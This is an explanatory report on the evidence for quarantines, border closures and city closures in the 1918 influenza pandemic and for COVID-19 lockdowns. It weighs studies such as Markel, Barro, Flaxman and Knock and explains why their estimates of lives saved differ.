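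The two halves of Samoa in 1918 come closest to an experiment on closing a border. On 7 November the steamer *Talune* docked at Apia, in Western Samoa, with influenza on board. The New Zealand military administration let its passengers land, and about 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population. In neighbouring American Samoa, governor John Poyer quarantined arriving ships, and islanders watched the coast for boats from the west. Nobody there died of the pandemic. The two populations shared a language and way of life, so it is hard to explain the difference by anything but the quarantine.

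Australia began quarantining ships in October 1918 and delayed its main influenza outbreak until January 1919. The outbreak then killed about 12,000 to 15,000 people in a population of five million. New Zealand, which had no comparable quarantine, lost about 9,000 people out of little more than a million. Australia's quarantine delayed the outbreak by only about three months, but the virus may have become less deadly by the time it arrived.

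Markel, Stern and colleagues (2006), in *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic*, searched for communities on the American mainland that had at most one death in the autumn wave, and found six. One was Gunnison, a Colorado mountain town of 1,329 people, where the surrounding county closed itself to outsiders from 31 October 1918 to 20 January 1919. The town had no cases, and the rest of the county had two cases and one death. The naval training station on Yerba Buena Island, in San Francisco Bay, also closed itself to outsiders and kept about 6,000 people free of influenza for two months. People in both places had watched the disease move west since August and had time to prepare.

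Markel and colleagues chose these places because they had escaped influenza, so the comparison leaves out towns that closed their borders and caught it anyway. One of the six, the village of Fletcher, Vermont, had no sequestration and recorded only two cases. Markel and colleagues say they can't prove the measures worked anywhere, and that the evidence is strongest for Yerba Buena and possibly Gunnison.

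*Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) uses newspapers, government records and death certificates to study 14 districts and towns in Alaska. Eight escaped the first wave. They restricted travel or quarantined arrivals, with armed guards at stations on the trails. The largest, Fairbanks, had 3,511 people and kept its restrictions for 80 days. Health officers there examined residents regularly and gave the healthy ones a band to wear. The Native villages of White Mountain, Elim and Chignik also escaped, after setting up their own quarantines.

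Influenza got into the other six. At Cape Nome, the last steamer of the season, the *Victoria*, arrived on 20 October. The health officer lifted the quarantine after three days because none of the passengers had symptoms. Deaths began within two weeks, and 334 of about 3,900 people died. Authorities in Fiji and Tahiti had made the same mistake with passengers who looked healthy. Three days is too short even for one person, because influenza symptoms can take four days to appear. Passengers held together can also keep infecting each other, so the Habsburg stations restarted the count whenever someone fell ill.

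Geography explains some of Alaska's success. All six places that had outbreaks were on the coast, where steamers stopped, while six of the eight that escaped were inland. Light snow that autumn also made sled travel harder. Some restrictions began so late that the threat may already have passed. The town of Marshall, for example, did not close until 24 January 1919, when it shut for two weeks. Nome is better evidence than any of the places that escaped, because the record shows how the infection got in and what officials did just before.

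### Island borders in the COVID-19 pandemic

The historian Chase-Levenson told Medical Xpress (2022) that it is hard to say whether old-style quarantine would have stopped COVID-19, because far more people travel now than in 1918, let alone in the eighteenth century. Three island governments came close to testing whether it would.

Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day the outbreak became public. It closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020, within a day of New Zealand and Australia. All three then required arrivals to quarantine for about two weeks. Taiwan often let people do this at home, while the other two used guarded hotels. By the end of 2021, COVID-19 had killed about 10 people per million in New Zealand, 36 in Taiwan and fewer than 90 in Australia, compared with about 2,500 in the United States.

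New Zealand and Australia already had local cases when they closed their borders, so the closures alone weren't enough, and they also used lockdowns to stop transmission inside. New Zealand had no known active cases by 8 June 2020. From then on, its closed border protected a population without the virus, where each infected arrival matters most.

The virus also got through closed borders. In May 2020 it spread from travellers to staff at quarantine hotels in Melbourne, and the resulting outbreak caused about 18,000 infections and nearly 800 deaths. Taiwan shortened the quarantine for airline pilots to three days in April 2021, and an outbreak linked to aircrew and an airport hotel followed within weeks. That outbreak led to most of the deaths Taiwan recorded that year.

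Most countries closed too late or only partly. The United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China from 2 February 2020, but let its own citizens return and left travel from Europe open until mid-March. By then the virus, brought mostly from Europe, was spreading in New York. Being an island did not protect Britain, which left its border largely open in early 2020. Geneticists later identified more than a thousand separate introductions of the virus there, mainly from Spain, France and Italy.

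### Why some borders held

Suppose n infected travellers reach a closed border, and each has a small chance p of starting an outbreak inside. The expected number of outbreaks is n × p, and the chance of having none is about e^(−np). If 1,000 infected people arrive and one in 500 starts an outbreak, the country should expect two outbreaks and has a 14% chance of avoiding them altogether. Halving the number of arrivals raises that chance to 37%. A border that stops almost every infection can therefore still let one start an outbreak every year or so, and whether that outbreak becomes a disaster depends on how quickly people inside can stop it.

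This helps explain why entry points matter so much. American Samoa had one main harbour to watch, and Gunnison had a few mountain roads. The Habsburgs had neither advantage, so they used thousands of men to force travellers into eighteen stations. Fewer entry points also make it easier to properly quarantine everyone who arrives. Australia and New Zealand limited arrivals to the number their quarantine hotels could hold, which reduced n as well as p but stranded many of their own citizens abroad.

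A country is safest if it closes its border before the infection arrives, but New Zealand and Australia closed slightly late and then cleared the infection inside the country. That is only realistic while there are few cases. Clearing even a few hundred cases took a lockdown, and many European countries had thousands of undetected infections by the time they considered closing.

A closed border also leaves people without immunity, so its value depends on what happens before it opens. Gunnison could wait for the worst of the wave to pass. New Zealand vaccinated about 90% of people aged 12 and over before it allowed the virus to spread widely, and by the end of 2022 its death toll was only about 450 per million. Hong Kong kept COVID-19 out about as well for two years, with just over 200 deaths, but most of its residents over 80 were not fully vaccinated when the Omicron variant got through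 in early 2022. About 9,000 people, or some 1,200 per million, died in a few months.

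## Did closing American cities save lives in 1918?

Large American cities could not keep the 1918 influenza out by closing their borders, as Gunnison did, because trains and troops kept arriving. City governments instead tried to cut contact among their own residents. Cities that acted early had peak death rates about half as high as those of cities that acted late. Their total deaths were also lower, but only by about a fifth, and it is much less certain that the closures caused that difference.

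### What the cities closed

Markel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) compiled the fullest record in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*. The team, which included some of the researchers who studied Gunnison, used more than 1,100 sources to establish when 43 cities imposed and lifted measures between September 1918 and February 1919.

Every city adopted at least one of three measures: closing schools, banning public gatherings, and requiring isolation or quarantine. These measures were much lighter than a lockdown. A gathering ban typically closed saloons, theatres and sports events, and either banned indoor meetings or moved them outdoors. Outdoor gatherings often continued, and there is no record of a city closing its grocery or drug stores. Many cities staggered business hours, but few closed businesses in general.

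The closures were also short. Forty of the 43 cities closed their schools at some point, and the median closure across all 43 was six weeks in total. The most common combination of measures, closed schools and a gathering ban, lasted a median of four weeks. New York, Chicago and New Haven never officially closed their schools, although around 45% of Chicago's pupils were absent at the peak.

### St. Louis and Philadelphia

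On 28 September 1918, about 200,000 people gathered in Philadelphia for a parade to sell war bonds. Influenza Archive, an online history of the pandemic in American cities, describes a massive rise in cases within days, while officials hesitated. The city took its first measures on 3 October.

The historian George Dehner told Dave Roos that infections in Philadelphia were already accelerating by the time of the parade, which popular accounts tend to blame. The dates support him. Weekly deaths from influenza and pneumonia passed twice their normal level on 25 September, three days before the parade, and the people who died had probably caught the virus about ten days earlier.

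St. Louis's health commissioner, Max Starkloff, called a meeting on 7 October, when the city had just over a hundred civilian cases and the nearby army post had 900. Several people at the meeting opposed mass closures, according to the Influenza Archive, but the group authorized Starkloff to order them. The first measures began the next day, and the city kept schools closed and gatherings banned for about ten weeks each.

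The table shows these two cities and eight others, using data from Markel and colleagues. The delay is the time from the day weekly deaths passed twice their normal level to the first measure. A measure-day is one day of one type of measure, so a day with closed schools and a gathering ban counts as two. Deaths are the number above the normal level per 100,000 people.

| City | Delay (days) | Measure-days | Deaths in worst week of first peak | Total deaths over 24 weeks |
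|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 1 | 143 | 30 | 358 |
| Milwaukee | 5 | 132 | 36 | 292 |
| Minneapolis | 6 | 116 | 38 | 267 |
| St. Paul | 35 | 28 | 56 | 413 |
| Grand Rapids | 17 | 62 | 15 | 211 |
| Kansas City | 0 | 170 | 58 | 580 |
| New York | −11 | 73 | 90 | 452 |
| San Francisco | 11 | 67 | 143 | 673 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 | 53 | 131 | 807 |
| Philadelphia | 8 | 51 | 250 | 748 |

Philadelphia's first peak was eight times as high as St. Louis's, but its total deaths were only about twice as high. The eightfold figure also exaggerates the difference between the cities' worst weeks, because St. Louis had a second, higher peak. Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, reports that in each of 45 cities the worst week had at least 2.8 times as many deaths as the average week. For St. Louis, that implies a worst week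 of at least 42 deaths per 100,000, so Philadelphia's peak was at most six times as high.

St. Louis also had more warning than Philadelphia. Philadelphia had its first case on 27 August and St. Louis on 23 September, so Starkloff had almost four more weeks to watch what influenza did elsewhere.

### The three studies of 2007

Before 2007, most experts believed that the closures had failed. A World Health Organization group wrote in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures* (2006) that the closures did not appear to have reduced transmission dramatically, but the group knew of no research that could have detected a partial effect. Three teams then looked for a partial effect.

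*Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) recorded the dates of 19 kinds of measures in 17 American cities. Cities that introduced several of them early had peak death rates about 50% lower than cities that did not. Total deaths were also about 20% lower in the cities that acted early, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

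Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, used an epidemic model to study 16 cities. They estimated that the measures cut transmission by up to 30–50% in the four most successful cities (San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City). The review *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* reports that they estimated a 10–30% reduction in deaths. Bootsma and Ferguson thought the overall effect was moderate because cities acted too late or reopened too early.

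Markel and colleagues compared cities by how quickly they acted. In the faster half, the median first peak was 68 deaths per 100,000 in a week, 46% lower than the 126 in the slower half. Median total deaths were 451 per 100,000 in the faster half, 22% lower than the 580 in the slower half. Both reductions are very close to what Hatchett and colleagues found. Cities that kept measures in place for longer also had fewer total deaths. But these relationships were weak. The rank correlation between delay and total deaths was 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in the cities' ranking.

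They took their strongest correlation, −0.74, as evidence that early action delayed the peak, but it is mostly an artefact of counting the days to the peak from the first measure. A city that acts a week earlier adds a week to that count even if its peak falls on the same date. Counted from the day deaths passed twice their normal level, the median fast city peaked after 20 days and the median slow city after about 22. St. Louis took 22 days and Philadelphia 21.

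The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all cover the same autumn and mostly the same cities. The 43 cities in the third study include all 17 from the first and 15 of the 16 from the second.

### Why total deaths fell less than the peak

A lower peak is useful in itself, because fewer people need a hospital bed in the same week. Lowering the peak probably saved fewer lives in 1918 than it would now, since doctors had few effective treatments. To reduce total deaths substantially, the closures had to prevent infections, not just spread them out.

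The number of infections a temporary closure can prevent depends on R0. The modelling review gives one estimate of 2 to 3 for 1918. In the simplest one-population model with R0 = 2, an outbreak infects 80% of people without intervention. R falls below 1 once 50% are immune, and the outbreak infects another 30% of the population only because there are still many active cases at that point.

A closure that ends without a vaccine can prevent only those extra infections. If a city reopens while fewer than half its residents are immune and the virus is still circulating, the outbreak grows again. A temporary closure can therefore prevent at most 37% of infections at R0 = 2, or 29% at R0 = 3. Real populations don't mix as evenly as the model assumes, but the estimates of 10 to 30% fewer deaths are about what we would expect from it.

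In the model, a strict closure can also save fewer people than a mild one. Cutting contact by 30% for the whole wave lowers R from 2 to 1.4, and 51% of people catch the virus, which creates just enough immunity to reopen safely. Cutting contact by 50% stops the outbreak from growing but leaves nearly everyone susceptible when the city reopens. The outbreak then becomes almost as large as it would have been with no closure.

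At least 18 of the 43 cities had a second peak, including all four where Bootsma and Ferguson found the most effective measures. Two of those four, San Francisco and Kansas City, had total death rates above the average of 500 per 100,000. Denver closed twice, had two peaks, and had a total death rate of 631 per 100,000. No city had a second peak while its first set of measures was still in force.

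If second peaks came from people who had escaped the first, cities with larger first peaks should have had smaller second ones. *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* (Jalali, Peterson and Galbadage, 2020) reports that earlier studies found this pattern. Markel and colleagues found no relationship between the severity of the autumn wave and that of the early 1919 wave, but they compared fixed calendar periods, so both of a city's peaks may have fallen in the same period.

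### Did the closures cause the difference?

Cities closed because deaths were rising, and deaths would eventually have fallen even if closing did nothing. Cities reopened because deaths were falling, so those with worse outbreaks may have kept their measures for longer. Bootsma and Ferguson themselves wrote that "causality will never be proven".

Barro, an economist, tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how much a city intervened but has no other effect on its deaths. His main instrument was distance from Boston, where the autumn wave began. Influenza generally reached distant cities later, and those cities used more measures. The analysis added Atlanta and Detroit to the 43 cities and adjusted for climate and each city's usual death rate from influenza and pneumonia.

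In Barro's study, 47 extra measure-days reduced the ratio of deaths in the worst week to deaths in the average week by about a quarter, and the evidence for this was strong. There was only weak evidence that they reduced total deaths. The estimated reduction was about 8% and not statistically significant, but the standard error allows for anything from about 23% fewer deaths to 6% more, so the result is compatible with the 20% reduction in the earlier studies. Gathering bans considered on their own, however, were significantly associated with fewer total deaths.

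Distance from Boston is also a questionable instrument, because people in distant cities had more time to prepare in every way and to become frightened. Bootsma and Ferguson found signs that people reduced their own contacts when many others were dying. Barro argues that hospitals could have done little with the extra time, and found no sign that distant cities had gained more immunity from the milder spring wave. But he concedes that his instruments may be too weak to give a reliable estimate for total deaths.

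Distance alone doesn't explain the pattern either. Western cities had the most warning, and several kept measures in force for more than 150 measure-days, but the region had 529 deaths per 100,000, nearly as many as the East's 555 and well above the 413 in the Midwest and South. Neighbouring Minneapolis and St. Paul had the same warning, but St. Paul waited 35 days to act and had a death rate 55% higher than Minneapolis's. Grand Rapids, however, waited 17 days and had the lowest death rate of all.

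Markel and colleagues argue that the measures themselves reduced deaths. They found no link between deaths and a city's size, density, or mix of ages and sexes. Virologists had identified one genetic variant of the virus from that autumn but had found no evidence that it was significantly more or less deadly. Markel and colleagues also argue that each city with two peaks acted as its own control, since deaths fell when measures began and typically rose after they ended. The rise is more persuasive than the fall, because cities reopened when deaths were already falling. Some of the second peaks might still have come if the measures had stayed in place.

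Critics also doubted that the official orders reflected what people did. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), the historian John Barry disputed the record for both cities and argued that New York announced a quarantine but probably never seriously enforced it. This matters because New York acted earliest. The Markel team replied on the CDC's website that several other studies supported its conclusions. Barro repeated the analysis with New York's quarantine set to zero, and the results barely changed.

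A sceptic quoted in CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* made the same objection more broadly, saying that nobody will ever know what people really did. Hatchett answered that the outcome matters more than whether the orders or private behaviour produced it. His answer is not quite enough for a government deciding whether to issue an order, because the order adds little if frightened people would have stayed at home anyway.

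### Fewer infections, or fewer pneumonias?

Most people who died in 1918 seem to have died of bacterial pneumonia that followed influenza. *The influenza of 1918* (Humphreys, 2018) cites a study of soldiers' lung tissue in which the virus had damaged the airways and bacteria had then invaded the lungs. *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (Brundage and Shanks, 2008) adds that in most populations, fewer than 5% of deaths came within three days of the first symptoms. The median time from first symptoms to death was seven to ten days, which is long enough for a second infection.

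They suggest that the closures worked mainly at this second stage. They doubt that the measures reduced influenza transmission much, because the disease spread so fast. Keeping sick people away from others may instead have protected the sick from bacteria while their lungs were most vulnerable.

Brundage and Shanks's best evidence comes from American troopships. Soldiers and marines travelling as passengers caught influenza at almost the same rate as the ships' permanent crews, but 6.4% of the infected passengers died, compared with 2.0% of the infected crew. They attribute differences like this to the bacteria that people were exposed to in crowded quarters. The passengers differed from the crew in other ways too, so crowding may not be the whole explanation.

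The city studies measure deaths, so they can't settle whether closures reduced infections or lowered the risk of pneumonia among infected people. Halving either would have reduced deaths by about the same amount. The difference matters for later epidemics because doctors can now treat bacterial pneumonia with antibiotics. If closures saved lives mainly by preventing pneumonia, the same closures would save fewer lives today.

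### Short closures with no vaccine to wait for

Barro offers two explanations for the small effect on total deaths. The measures may have been too short, or measures of this kind may only delay deaths. In 1918 these explanations were nearly the same, because the only vaccine available did not work. A city that reopened after a month exposed its uninfected residents to the same virus with no more protection than before. Barro cites Australia's low death rate after its ship quarantine as evidence that a longer delay could save lives.

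The American evidence is an association across a few dozen cities in a single season. It supports acting early and not reopening too soon, but it isn't enough to estimate precisely how many lives either would save. The 29–37% limit doesn't apply to a closure that lasts until people can be vaccinated, because those who avoid the first wave may never catch the disease unprotected, but no city in 1918 could test this.

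## How much did lockdowns reduce COVID-19 deaths?

In 2020 many governments tried to keep people apart until a vaccine arrived. Researchers have far better data on the results than they have for 1918, but they still disagree enormously about how many deaths were prevented. One well-known estimate is that restrictions saved 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by early May 2020. Another is that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3%.

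Both estimates could be roughly right, because the first measures the effect of everything people did to avoid one another, while the second measures only the extra effect of mandatory rules over advice. There is strong evidence that the overall fall in contact saved a great many lives, but it is much less certain how many of those lives governments could have saved by advice alone.

### Working back from deaths

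One way to estimate the effect is to fit a model of transmission to recorded deaths. In the best-known example, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman et al., 2020), a team at Imperial College London modelled 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 and considered five measures: self-isolation, social distancing, bans on public events, school closures and lockdown. The team used deaths because researchers consider them more reliable than reported cases, according to *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies*.

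The model gives each country a starting value of R and lowers it by some percentage for each measure in force. It uses these values to calculate each day's new infections and the deaths they should cause some weeks later. The researchers look for the percentages that best reproduce the deaths each country recorded.

*The coronavirus response* quotes the two results that attracted the most attention: the measures together prevented 3.1 million deaths (2.8 to 3.5 million), and lockdown cut transmission by 81% (75% to 87%). A cut of that size would bring R below 1 for any R0 up to about 5. The Belgian state used the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

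The 3.1 million is the difference between recorded deaths and the deaths expected in a scenario where R never falls in response to the epidemic. The 11 countries have about 375 million people, so if the virus kills 1% of those it infects, more than four-fifths of the population would have had to catch it by early May. That could only happen if people carried on as normal while hospitals filled up. Some would surely have stayed at home without being told to, so the figure is better read as the effect of all distancing than of government orders.

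Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) raised a different objection in a commentary on the paper. R falls by itself as an outbreak leaves fewer people susceptible, which explains some of the fall. This is true, but the effect was tiny in spring 2020. Flaxman et al. estimated that only 3.2% to 4.0% of the population had caught the virus by 4 May, and reviewers at Johns Hopkins NCRC, which assessed new COVID-19 research, found the estimates credible. Immunity in 4% of people lowers an R of 3 to about 2.9.

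### Why lockdown got the credit

The 81% figure is less well supported. In the first version of the work, *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Flaxman et al. (2020) assumed that R changes as soon as a measure begins, not gradually as people change their behaviour. But the measures came in quick succession. The UK asked people with symptoms to isolate on 12 March and imposed a full lockdown on 23 March. The time from infection to death varies by weeks between patients, so death counts can hardly show on which of those days transmission fell.

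Lockdown was the last measure introduced in every country that locked down. In the version of the model published in *Nature*, the last measure also had a country-specific effect, so the model could attribute to it any part of the fall in transmission that the other measures had not explained.

Sweden had no lockdown, but R fell there too. The model attributed Sweden's fall to a ban on public events, a measure it estimated to have almost no effect in the other ten countries. Kristian Soltesz, one of the critics, found this pattern almost too good to be true, as quoted in *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty. Elofsson and Bryant (2020), in *The limits of estimating COVID-19 intervention effects using Bayesian models*, also call the conclusion unsupported, although they describe the 81% as lockdown's share of the fall in R, which is a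 different quantity.

Lockdowns may still have worked. Soltesz thinks it entirely plausible that individual measures did, but says this model can't be used to estimate how well. Flaxman et al. had already warned that the five measures were introduced too close together to separate the effects of four of them. The criticism is that the same problem applies to the fifth, lockdown.

### Comparing places and dates

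Other researchers compare the growth of infections before and after a measure, or between places with different measures. One study, reported by Medical Xpress (2020), did this for hundreds of local measures in China, South Korea, Italy, Iran, France and the United States. It estimated that by 6 April 2020 the measures had prevented or delayed about 62 million confirmed cases, corresponding to some 530 million infections. But if people became more cautious on their own around the time a measure began, a before-and-after comparison counts the effect of their caution as an effect of the measure.

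Bendavid and colleagues tried to remove this voluntary part. They used Sweden and South Korea, which had no compulsory stay-at-home orders or business closures, to estimate what lighter measures would have achieved in eight other countries. The abstract, quoted in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), reports that growth in cases slowed significantly in nine of the ten countries after they introduced measures of any kind. After subtracting the effect of the lighter measures, the researchers found no clear additional benefit from the stricter ones in any country.

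This result does not show that the stricter measures did nothing, because with only two comparison countries, it depends on whether people in France or Italy would have behaved like Swedes or South Koreans if left to choose. South Korea also had an unusually good contact-tracing system, which most of the other countries could not have copied in March 2020. Sweden is a discouraging example in one respect, because by the end of 2020 its death rate from COVID-19 was about ten times Norway's.

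Phone data make it easier to see what people did without orders. Goolsbee and Syverson compared customer visits to businesses in neighbouring American counties with and without stay-at-home orders. Visits fell by about 60% overall, but the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of this. In Wuhan, by contrast, Fang and colleagues attributed most of the fall in departures to the cordon. The difference is not surprising, since police blocking a railway station left people less choice than an American stay-at-home order did.

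In November 2020, after a new variant spread from farmed mink, Denmark's government put seven of the eleven municipalities in North Jutland under much stricter rules than the other four, creating something close to a natural experiment. Kepp and Bjørnskov found that infections fell in both groups and had begun to fall before the rules took effect. This is evidence that additional orders don't always have large effects. However, the region had few cases, and mass testing began at the same time, so the result may not apply to a country with a fast-growing outbreak and little testing.

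All such comparisons have the same problem as the studies of 1918. Governments impose strict rules when an outbreak is bad, so a study that does not fully adjust for this will make lockdowns look less effective than they were.

### Pooling the studies

The most disputed meta-analysis of lockdowns is by the economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke, who first circulated it in 2022. It averages the results of many studies that used observed deaths, and leaves out forecasts from epidemic models. Critics of lockdown usually quote an average reduction in COVID-19 deaths of just over 3%, the figure given in an opinion piece in UnHerd (2025).

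That figure measures the effect of the typical compulsory policy of spring 2020 relative to a policy of recommendations alone. It does not show what would have happened if governments had done nothing, let alone if people had not changed their behavior.

Epidemiologists also objected to the choice of studies. Herby and colleagues count any compulsory measure as a lockdown, which groups stay-at-home orders with much lighter rules. They exclude epidemic models, which removes some weak evidence but also most of the research that explicitly represents how infections multiply. Their average gives more weight to studies with smaller statistical errors, so a few studies have a large influence on the result. Such studies can still be badly biased by the link between strict rules and bad outbreaks described above.

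The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reached a far more favourable conclusion in a set of evidence reviews in 2023. It found that distancing measures and lockdowns were repeatedly associated with large reductions in transmission, especially when governments combined several measures and introduced them while infections were low. Its reviewers mostly counted and described studies, the great majority of which were observational. If most of these studies don't separate the effect of government orders from that of voluntary caution, their agreement doesn't show that the orders caused the reductions.

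### Why the answers differ so much

| Estimate | What it measures | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaxman et al. | All measures in 11 European countries, to 4 May 2020 | No change in behaviour | 3.1 million deaths prevented |
| Study in Medical Xpress | Local measures in six countries, to 6 April 2020 | Growth without the measures | 530 million infections prevented or delayed |
| Bendavid and colleagues | Stay-at-home orders and business closures in eight countries | Lighter measures in Sweden and South Korea | No clear additional effect on case growth |
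| Herby and colleagues | Compulsory measures, spring 2020 | Recommendations only | Just over 3% fewer deaths |

Most of the disagreement comes from the third column. The effect of the orders is hard to separate from that of voluntary caution, even in principle, because people also learn from an order how serious the danger is, and advice may work better when people expect an order to come later.

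Researchers disagree about which countries locked down. Hassan, Haque and Tozal (2021), in *Efficacy of the Confinement Policies on the COVID-19 Spread Dynamics*, list Denmark and Switzerland among countries that flattened their outbreaks without a lockdown. Flaxman et al. count both as having had one. Both governments closed schools and many businesses but let people leave home freely, so either label is defensible. The label a study chooses determines whether it treats these countries as evidence that lockdowns worked or that lockdowns were unnecessary.

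Estimates also depend on when lockdowns began and when a study stops counting deaths. Deaths follow infections by about three weeks, so many of the people who died in the first weeks of a lockdown had caught the virus before it began. An order issued close to the peak can't prevent those deaths, and averaging it with earlier orders makes the typical lockdown look weak. Studies that stop in early summer make lockdowns look too effective, because they count every postponed death as prevented.

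Some critics prefer to count deaths from all causes, which would include any that the restrictions caused, for example by discouraging people from seeking treatment. UnHerd cites one study that found the UK's lockdowns raised excess deaths, and another that found no evidence of lives saved anywhere. All-cause deaths are the right total for judging a policy as a whole, but they don't make it easier to work out what would have happened without the policy. A country with a severe outbreak will also have many excess deaths and probably strict rules too.

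### Which measures have the best support?

The most useful attempt to separate the effects of these measures is a 2021 study in *Science* by Brauner and colleagues, which covered 41 countries during the first wave. Governments introduced measures in different orders and at different intervals, so the estimate for each measure depended less on which one came last. Closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing businesses with face-to-face contact each reduced transmission considerably. Adding a stay-at-home order reduced it only a little further.

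Governments normally issued stay-at-home orders on top of the other closures, so that last result reflects what an order added once most places to go had already shut. An order issued first would probably have had a larger effect.

The estimate for schools is less certain. Schools and universities usually closed at about the same time, so the study could not separate their effects, and closing schools may also have alarmed parents into staying at home. Sharma and colleagues later used similar methods on Europe's second wave and found that limits on gatherings were still effective but closing schools had a smaller effect, perhaps because schools had by then introduced precautions.

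The pattern was somewhat different in poorer countries. Zamanzadeh and Cavoli (2022), in *The effect of nonpharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 infections*, studied the first 100 days of government action in 37 low- and middle-income countries. School closures, stay-at-home rules and contact tracing were associated with fewer new infections, but business closures were not. When the analysis included factors such as income inequality, tourism and quality of government together, the effect of school closures persisted, but the estimated effect of stay-at-home rules shrank by two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. Business closures may have failed because many people in these countries work informally, in places that no official order would close. Zamanzadeh and Cavoli also cite a study of about 4,000 Italian municipalities, which found that closing businesses, particularly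 in retail and hospitality, did reduce deaths.

Limits on gatherings therefore have the most consistent support, followed by closing crowded indoor businesses in rich countries. School closures appear to have worked in the first wave, though it is unclear how much of the effect was due to the children themselves. The case for a stay-at-home order is strongest when lighter measures have failed to bring R below 1. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) concluded that this was England's situation in autumn 2020, in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Limiting gatherings to six people and restricting the worst-hit areas slowed the virus, but in their model only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1.

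### One week earlier in England

The dispute became political again in November 2025, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, reported on the government's decisions. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The Inquiry also found that if the government had introduced its voluntary measures before 16 March, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. It rejected the view that the lockdown itself was a mistake.

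The 23,000 comes from Knock and colleagues, a team at Imperial that included several of the researchers behind the European study. They fitted a more detailed model to each of England's seven health service regions, using hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys as well as deaths. They then changed the dates:

| Change to the first lockdown | Estimated effect on deaths in England |
|---|---|
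| Start a week earlier | 25,600 instead of 48,600 by 1 July (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400) |
| Start a week later | 132,800 instead of 48,600 by 1 July (91,900 to 180,700) |
| End two weeks earlier | 9,400 more by 2 December (from 6,300 fewer to 26,800 more) |
| End two weeks later | 8,300 fewer by 2 December (1,100 to 14,100 fewer) |

In this model, starting the lockdown one week earlier prevents more deaths than extending it by two weeks, because the outbreak is still doubling at the start. The estimate for an earlier start is uncertain, however, with an interval of about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths.

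The Inquiry's executive summary did not mention this range and stated that modelling had "established" the result. Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected on behalf of the UK's statistics regulator that this overstated how certain the figure was. He had also asked Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, what the scenario contained. It moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so England began distancing on 9 March in the model. The executive summary described only a lockdown on or just after 16 March, which would presumably have saved fewer lives.

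Connah (2026), the Inquiry's secretary, replied the same day that the wording had been "too definitive". He noted that the main report used more cautious language and that the paper had not made its scenario clear. He wrote that the conclusion about timing stood because it rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard. Humpherson had not questioned that conclusion, but others did. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

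An average reduction in deaths of only 3% from lockdowns is compatible with Ferguson's scenario, in which acting a week earlier halves deaths, although UnHerd argues otherwise. The 3% compares compulsory measures with advice, and Ferguson's scenario brings both forward. Even someone who thinks voluntary distancing accounted for nearly all of the reduction in deaths should expect a large benefit from starting it a week sooner.

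The effect of locking down earlier depends mainly on how fast the outbreak was growing. The UK government's *Reasonable Worst Case Planning Scenario* of late March 2020 used a doubling time of 3.3 days, at which infections grow more than fourfold in a week. At that rate, introducing every measure a week earlier would prevent about three-quarters of infections. In a second model of England, from *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, acting a week earlier led to 74% fewer confirmed cases and 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, and cut the lockdown from 69 days to 35.

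Knock and colleagues estimate a smaller reduction, of just under half. One likely reason is that care homes accounted for 28% of deaths, and infections there continued to rise after the lockdown began. The Italian study's estimate is lower still, at 25% of the lives lost if closures had come a week earlier.

Locking down a week earlier helps less if people have already reduced their contacts. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a modelling study of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, found that locking down one or two weeks earlier would have substantially reduced hospital admissions in most cases. Starting the second lockdown one week earlier, however, would have made no clear difference. People had begun to reduce their contacts before that lockdown started, and they kept more of their contacts during it than during the other two.

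Estimates of the share of deaths that an earlier start would have prevented therefore range from a quarter to perhaps three-quarters. All of them depend on models, but the conclusion that starting earlier would have reduced deaths is about as secure as anything in this subject, because it follows from exponential growth and doesn't depend on whether orders work better than advice.

### What the delay was worth once vaccines came

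The 23,000 figure covers only deaths up to 1 July 2020. Knock and colleagues point out that an earlier first lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune by the autumn. They estimate that R was 0.88 midway through England's second lockdown and would have been 1.05 without immunity from earlier infection. England would also have had to act earlier in the autumn to keep the benefit of an earlier first lockdown.

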